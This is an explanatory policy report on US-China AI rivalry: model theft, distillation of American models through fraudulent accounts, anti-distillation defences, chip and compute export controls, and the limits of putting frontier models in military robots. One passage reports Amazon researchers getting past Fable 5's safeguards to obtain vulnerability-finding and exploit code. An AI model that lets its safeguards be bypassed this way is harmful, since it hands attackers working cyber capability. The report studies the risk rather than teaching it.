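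The term "algorithmic secrets" covers a model's architecture and everything the lab has learned about training, such as which data to use, in what order, and which promising ideas failed. Some of these secrets are short enough to pass on in conversation. A lab can sue a former employee who takes documents, but it can hardly stop that person from remembering that an approach didn't work.

The value of a stolen training method can be estimated roughly in chips. If a method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the computing power, learning it is worth as much as doubling the number of chips used for that training, or a little over three months by the Institute for Progress's estimate. But a method developed for an American lab's chips and software may take a rival months to adapt, and the rival might have discovered it anyway.

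Mathur reported that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect such secrets. This is likely to slow research considerably, because researchers make progress by comparing results and copying each other's code. If only ten people know about a failed experiment, others in the same company may waste weeks repeating it. Restricting access to the weights slows a lab's work much less, since most of its staff never need to handle the file.

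Better protection of weights would not have stopped Ding or the intruder in OpenAI's forum. A government that wants to keep its lead would have to protect both the weights and the knowledge needed to train a model. But a government that mainly fears a terrorist or a criminal with a dangerous model can concentrate on the weights, because such a thief could do nothing with the training knowledge.

### How distillation works

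A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then choosing one. In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. The developer feeds the student a question and the teacher's answer, and a program checks the probability the student gave each word in that answer. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's word a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. Training changes the student's weights to lower the total penalty over all the answers.

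Distilling a competitor's model is less efficient than distilling one's own. A developer that owns both models can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers, as well as on the answers themselves. For the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.07, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. An outside customer usually sees only the word "Canberra" and would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities.

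The teacher's answers are still far more useful than ordinary web pages. The developer can ask for worked solutions to the tasks its own model does badly, then discard the bad solutions, for instance by running any code they contain to see whether it works. It can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts instead of hiring expensive human experts.

DeepSeek measured the effect in January 2025 by training a model with 32 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples. Most were worked solutions by DeepSeek's own larger and stronger model, R1. On the problems of a difficult American mathematics competition, the trained Qwen model scored 72.6 percent and R1 scored 79.8 percent. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without R1's solutions, by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. That version scored 47 percent.

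The experiment also shows that a distiller needs a well-trained student to start with. Alibaba had already trained this one on a vast amount of text, and without that the examples would have done little. Mathematics was also a favourable test, because a computer can check the answers and the examples closely resembled the competition. The student learns only from the questions the developer thinks to ask, so it can match its teacher on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Distillation does not reveal the teacher's weights or how its makers trained it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error. A lab that relies on distillation also has to wait for a better teacher, so it can catch up much more easily than it can take the lead.

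### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September threat report again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the labs the company accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

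On 8 September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They said the companies had bought access through middlemen to get around American firms' ban on Chinese customers, and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

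Their boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek acknowledged when it published the figure that it covered only the final training run and excluded research and failed experiments.

The quantity of data alone does not show that distillation is central. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of the total. A small quantity can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, as DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen showed. But volume does not track success very well. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000, yet MiniMax's models were not clearly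 better. These figures include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies' broader finding that large-scale distillation took place does not depend on this list.

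They were more specific about Moonshot's Kimi K3, writing that Moonshot trained it with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used that data only in the final stages of training. It must have built the base model earlier, with its own chips and methods and perhaps with data from older American models. It then seems to have refined the base model with data from the best American model, within weeks of the American model's release.

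Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is not in itself illegal. The American objection is to fraudulent accounts and to breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Defenders of the Chinese labs also point out that American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the security concern would be the same if every exchange had been legal.

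### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Officials and people close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which is close to what Chan told Congress. Each side has an interest in its answer, because if China's progress is mostly copied, American companies can restore their lead by closing accounts, and Chinese engineers deserve less credit.

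The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months, which falls between the two positions. If that is right, Chinese labs would be roughly a year behind without distillation, instead of six to eight months. That is a large effect, but a country only a year behind with far fewer chips must also have good engineers. The estimate does not separate unauthorised distillation from other ways of learning from American models, such as training on AI-written pages on the public web.

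A better test would be to stop distillation and see whether the gap widens. American companies have begun trying to stop it. Chinese labs particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers, because a model learns more from training on worked solutions than on answers alone. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of that reasoning. According to ai.rud.is, it went further with Fable 5 by having a smaller model paraphrase many of the remarks Fable makes between actions.

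Anthropic then tested the new protection by simulating a theft. It trained base models on records of Fable 5's real answers, with and without the protection, and compared the results. Models trained on the protected answers improved much less at programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company described the defence as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around it. The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company that did so would have to be confident in its suspicions to avoid selling bad answers to honest customers.

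Late in 2026, there were signs that the gap between American and Chinese models might be growing, including Ahmed's report that it could reach nine months. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post attributed the change partly to American companies making distillation harder. It is too early to tell whether that is right. The US government tightened its chip rules in the same months, and Anthropic was improving its models on some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the gap might have widened anyway. The evidence for the commenter's explanation would be stronger if Chinese models fell behind mainly in the skills that the new defences protect best, such as programming, while keeping up in others.

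Defences against distillation can also make theft more likely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive whenever a company makes its models harder or more expensive to use without safeguards. For a Chinese lab that can buy millions of answers cheaply, stealing the weights is hardly worth the risk. If American companies cut off that supply while their weights remain at SL3, China's intelligence services will have more reason to attempt a theft that the companies are not yet equipped to stop.

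## What export controls restrict, and what they have achieved

Export controls limit what companies may sell, send abroad or rent out. They do little to prevent theft, because spies ignore licensing rules, but they make a stolen or distilled model less useful by keeping its new owner short of chips. Since 2022 the US government has tried to control chips, model weights and, most recently, the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. For 18 days in June 2026 it also controlled any foreigner's use of two models.

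### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls goods with both civilian and military uses, decides which exports need a licence based on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and Nvidia's AI chips fall under 3A090. A company may ship such a chip to Japan without a licence, but needs one to ship it to China or any of the 21 other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes.

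The controls still apply after an item's first sale, such as when a buyer in Singapore resells an American server. They also cover chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American technology. An exporter may need a licence even for a harmless destination if it knows that the buyer plans a restricted use. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable.

When an export requires a licence, BIS may still allow it. BIS may consider applications case by case, or it may start from a presumption of denial, which usually amounts to a refusal. It can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule.

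### From the first chip ban to the H200

The controls of October 2022 limited how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China legally until BIS changed the limits a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the rules had allowed, so its success in early 2025 did not show that the controls had failed, although some commentators took it as proof.

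The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips as well as to buy them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them from China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need, as 80,000 Hours notes.

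On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the new policy in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The same applies to other chips whose processing speed and memory speed fall below certain limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed those limits.

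The exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order. Its total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Buyers must screen their own customers. Buyers that sell AI services must also promise to disclose any transfer of model weights, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm.

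Under these rules, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200 chips for a data centre in China than for one abroad. BIS will consider an application to send them to the company's data centre in Shanghai, but by default it will refuse one to send them to the company's data centre in Malaysia.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the limit on volume would still let about a million H200s into China. That would have increased China's computing power by more than a third, based on ChinaTalk's rough estimate of the existing total. But Beijing then held up most of the imports, so the American decision changed much less than its supporters and critics expected.

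### The limit on rented chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have usually been able to rent them. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of the rented machines are in Malaysia and Singapore.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that companies headquartered in China, or in another D:5 country, will be able to use more than a set amount of computing power there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP.

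TPP measures a chip's computing power. BIS calculates it by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, which gives the same TPP. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. TechCrunch arrived at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

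Lawyers at WilmerHale call the threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it still allows enough computing power for serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 760 H100s could match in about five months. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives would now be over the limit. If each of their 300 servers held the usual eight chips, and the chips were as fast as H100s, they rented about three times as much computing power as the rule allows without a licence.

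BIS counts the chips available to all such customers at one data centre, or at several that share work over a network. On its face, this lets a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The company would find it very hard to combine them to train one large model, but it could use them to run models for its own customers or to run separate experiments.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. An operator that bought its servers for German customers needs permission before it gives a Chinese company access above the limit. The supplier must check who the operator's customers are, and if the operator won't or can't say, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping (National Law Review, 2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also necessary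 when someone else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American or has an American parent company. Renting chips to a Chinese company purely for recommending products or videos remains legal, provided the exporter reports it.

It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to rented computing power. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. The new rule partly avoids the problem by attaching conditions to the hardware rather than the rental. That works less well for data centres that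 were already serving Chinese customers, which have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which existing prohibition those licences would lift.

### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned a worldwide licensing system for chips, but it also placed model weights under export control for the first time. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, but exempted open-weight models.

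An American lab may put a copy of its model's weights in a data centre abroad to give customers there faster answers. The rule would have let the government decide which countries could host such copies and how well the operators had to protect them. A licence requirement could not have stopped a hacker, and American labs seldom want to hand their best weights to a foreign company.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, in the same document that restricted rented chips. American export law therefore has detailed provisions for servers rented abroad but no standing control specifically for model weights, though BIS could still restrict one company's weights by letter.

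### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

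Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon operational and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. If that is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them.

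Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used that power before. The second is a clause in the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". The clause targets the military intelligence and reconnaissance services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

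The government used that clause to restrict a finished AI model, and not just the chips behind it, out of fear of a rival's army. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some basis. But a clause about the military intelligence services of a few countries is a weak reason to keep a model from a Canadian law office or a Japanese bank. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

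Another objection is that a person who uses a model exports nothing. A customer in Toronto receives text, not the model. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat the remote use of software this way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **Weights** fit export law best, because passing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect a lab's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the fault.
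- **Dangerous answers** might count as technology, since the law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That would justify blocking certain answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters don't work.
- **Access to the running model** is the most doubtful, and it is what the order restricted.

The government could argue that giving customers access to a model gives the model away, because they can distil it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing the model to ordinary software, which usually comes in a form that only machines read. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from that form to something like the original code, yet the regulations do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

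Some critics thought the order would defeat its own purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" to ban Britons from the best American models while favouring chip exports to China. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, taking their knowledge of training methods with them.

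On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the order entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but caused more false alarms in ordinary programming. The withdrawal did not settle whether the order had been legal. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had challenged it in court a week earlier.

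No binding rule has replaced the controls that Lutnick withdrew. His withdrawal letter gives no criteria for bringing them back, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, not peace treaty*. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary this is when a company that declines might receive a letter like Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal", S&P Global (2026) reported. OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

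The White House finished a framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Six AI companies promised audits and outside evaluations in a one-page accord they signed with Trump on 29 September (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). These measures mainly target unsafe releases. Once an American model is on sale, the company's own terms of service are the main barrier to Chinese customers.

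### How American chips still reach China

The Trump administration left it unclear whether suppliers needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that a licence was required. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had existed since 2023. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites Chris McGuire as saying that, in the year before the guidance, such subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and had very likely done so "at scale".

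Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reported a claim that the subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the number unclear. Orders from Southeast Asia surged that year, but the region was also building data centres for other customers. The guidance did not require anyone to switch off chips already running.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network that had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Its members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy some 5,000 chips, or roughly 0.2 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought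 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range runs from an amount that would hardly matter to China's AI industry to a major source of supply.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. American officials have reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. As of July 2026, however, BIS had not added anyone to that list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

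Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. On 3 December, he told the Senate that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips to China, PBS News reported. He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek, but lawmakers indicated they would keep investigating.

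None of this shows where Megaspeed's chips are or who uses them. If Chinese companies only rented them in Southeast Asia, that may have been legal before November 2026. BIS now says a supplier already needed a licence if a Chinese company was using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

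Chinese companies also buy chips that fall just below the limits. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. BIS cannot easily stop this, because a limit low enough to cover these cards would also restrict sales to ordinary consumers.

Enforcement has sometimes had a visible effect. After the United States threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But some of those servers may have reached China through other countries instead, or stayed in Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent them.

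### What Huawei can make

Huawei makes most of China's own chips, and the usual forecasts of its output overstate China's self-sufficiency. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C calculates about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so Huawei's planned output would provide as much computing power as about 480,000 H100s. The H200s held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission would add more computing power than that.

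Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited officials who said that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to make it more than two million processor dies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Each 910C contains two, so the dies were enough for about a million chips.

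Memory is the other shortage. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. As the stockpiles run down, the controls could restrict Huawei more in 2027 than in 2025, unless Chinese memory makers expand in time to fill the gap. 80,000 Hours also projects that American chips will still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

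These figures are good evidence that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory have held Huawei back. Huawei has plenty of customers and government support, and it would hardly have needed shell companies to obtain dies if it could make them in China. The figures don't show whether the controls have held back Chinese AI, since a Chinese lab can do without Huawei if it can rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia.

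### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Some of the best evidence of the controls' effect comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. He said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. But DeepSeek grew out of a profitable investment fund, so it may have had fewer money worries than most developers.

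China's leading AI companies would probably have far less computing power than their American rivals even without export controls, so the gap is limited evidence that the controls have worked. American companies started earlier and have much more to spend. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Most other countries could buy Nvidia's chips freely, and they still have far fewer than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power.

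Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips Chinese labs would have had without them. Under the Institute for Progress's estimate of how computing power translates into lead time, the controls have added about three months to the labs' lag if the labs would otherwise have had twice as many chips. If they would have had four times as many, the controls have added about 6.5 months, nearly the whole of the present gap. If renting, smuggling and buying graphics cards have made up for almost everything the labs lost, the controls have cost them money but delayed them very little.

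The same method gives a rough forecast of the new rental limit's effect. ChinaTalk thinks China rents a fifth of its computing power abroad. Losing that share would increase China's lag by only about a month. A lab that did three-quarters of its work on rented machines would fall behind by about 6.5 months, close to the six months in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis. Both figures assume that BIS refuses the licences and the labs find no substitutes.

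The chip shortage may also have led Chinese engineers to do more with each chip. DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800's slow connections and has published how it did so. Some of that work would have been useful even with unlimited chips, because every lab wants to cut its costs. But if the shortage led DeepSeek to make discoveries sooner than it otherwise would have, those discoveries offset part of the delay the controls caused.

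Researchers cannot observe how China would have done if it had been able to buy chips freely from 2022 onwards, so they have to look for smaller comparisons. The rule on rented chips should provide one after 17 February 2027. A widening gap between American and Chinese models could have other causes, because American labs are also making distillation harder and speeding up their own research. Comparing Chinese labs with each other would be more informative. If the controls matter, the labs that relied most on data centres abroad should fall behind those that trained mainly on machines at home.

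## From a copied model to a robot soldier

Even if China had copied an American frontier model and had enough chips to run it, building robot soldiers would require a further step, from a file of weights in a data centre to a machine that finds and attacks people. A language model takes in text, and often pictures, and produces text, including computer code. A fighting robot has to cross broken ground, recognise what it sees, and keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio.

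### The parts of a fighting robot

Besides its weapon, a robot soldier needs everything in this table.

| Part | What it has to do | What a stolen language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Carry the weapon and survive falls | Help with design calculations |
| **Power** | Run the motors and computer for hours | Very little |
| **Sensors** | Measure the surroundings and the robot's own joints | Very little |
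| **Control of movement** | Turn "go forward" into commands to each motor, many times a second | Code and simulations, but it is too slow to do the job itself |
| **Perception** | Find people, vehicles and obstacles in the sensor data | Labels for training images, and some slow interpretation of pictures |
| **Tactical decisions** | Choose where to go, what to attack and when to stop | The decisions themselves, of uncertain quality |
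| **Communications** | Exchange orders and images despite jamming | Software, but no radios |
| **Training data** | Show the robot's software how to move and what targets look like | Simulated scenes, but no recordings of real robots |
| **Mass production** | Build thousands at a bearable price | Very little |

Only the tactical decisions could come straight from the stolen model. It could read an order, divide the work among several robots and change the plan when one reported a blocked stairway, though it might not do this well. Chinese defence researchers have complained that DeepSeek's models sometimes give unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

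The model would be more useful to the engineers who build the robot. They usually teach a legged robot to walk in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies try movements at once. A formula scores each attempt, for example by adding points for speed and deducting them for a fall, and training adjusts the control program to raise the score. Good formulas are hard to write. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities had GPT-4 write them for 29 simulated tasks, and its formulas beat those of human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. A year later, some of the same researchers used GPT-4 to help train a Unitree robot dog to balance on a yoga ball. GPT-4 was an ordinary commercial model, and anyone can now download models that write better code.

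The PLA has had similar help without stealing any weights. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters found the case when it reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and NDTV published the findings in *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*.

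Training data is harder to get. Language models learned to write from the web, but the web has no comparable record of the forces in a robot's knees as it climbs over rubble, so someone has to collect that data by running real robots. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for a system to gather and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published in September. Robot builders can also start from models trained specifically for robots, such as Isaac GR00T, a family of models that Nvidia publishes for anyone to use.

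China is strongest in several of the parts that a stolen model would hardly improve. Chinese manufacturers shipped about 95 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025, by BofA Global Research's count. A stolen model would be worth more to China than to a country with no robot factories, because China could quickly put any software advance into production. But its humanoids lack more than intelligence. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, also lists unsolved problems in movement and perception.

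Amodei could object that the table describes the models of 2026. An AI that surpassed human engineers at everything might also design better batteries and run the factories, which would strengthen every part. But people would still have to build and test physical machines, and China is well equipped to do both.

### Why a frontier model does not fit inside a robot

A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, is too large for any current robot's computer. Developers usually store each weight in 16 or eight bits, but they can round it to four with a modest loss of accuracy. Even at four bits, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes.

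IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) describes the humanoid that Nvidia offers researchers as a standard design. It has a Chinese body, Unitree's H2, which is nearly six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds. Its American computer, a Jetson T5000, has 128 gigabytes of memory, about a quarter of what the model's weights alone would need. The robot's other software has to share that memory.

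The robot's battery limits how much memory can be added. It stores 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours, so the robot uses about 320 watts on average. A server with eight H100 chips could hold the model, but it can draw around 10 kilowatts, which would empty the battery in under six minutes. The server also weighs nearly twice as much as the robot.

Smaller models fit easily on a robot's onboard computer. According to Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules*, Nvidia has announced two cheaper robot computers for early 2027, with 32 and 16 gigabytes of memory, and a model called Cosmos 3 Edge that can interpret a scene and choose actions on board.

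| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits per weight | Fits in 128 GB? | Fits in 32 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model | 1,000 billion | 500 GB | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | No | No |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion model | 70 billion | 35 GB | Yes | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge | 4 billion | 2 GB | Yes | Yes |

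Speed is also a limit. A computer running a model like Qwen-32B has to read all the model's weights from memory for each word or piece of a word it writes. The 32-gigabyte computer can read 273 gigabytes a second, so it could read Qwen's 16 gigabytes about 17 times a second. That is fast enough to discuss a plan but too slow to keep a legged robot upright. A much smaller program has to do that, because a legged robot's controller typically corrects its joints hundreds of times a second.

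Robot makers are also trying to use less memory, because it has become expensive. Several companies, including the Chinese humanoid maker UBTECH, cut their software's memory use by 15 gigabytes and moved from 64-gigabyte computers to 32-gigabyte ones, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026). Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider R1 far too big for small autonomous machines, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

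A thief could get round the problem by using the stolen model to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. Having the weights would make this more efficient. PLA researchers already know how to shrink models for the battlefield. In 2024 a team at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university, used distillation to fit an image-processing model on a drone, so that the drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operator. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea, according to NDTV.

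A small model trained to copy a larger one keeps only some of its abilities. Much of the loss is harmless, since a robot guarding a gate does not need to know the capital of Australia. The loss matters more when something unusual happens, such as a wounded soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his shoulder, because broad knowledge of human behaviour might prevent a killing.

Alternatively, the army could leave the full model in a data centre or an armoured truck and connect the robot to it by radio. The robot would send pictures and receive instructions such as "search the next building", while small programs on board handled its balance and steering. But an enemy can jam the radio, and is most likely to do so during a fight. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming but can snag or break. The army would still need a robot that could act sensibly without the remote model, or would have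 to accept that the robot stopped when the link failed.

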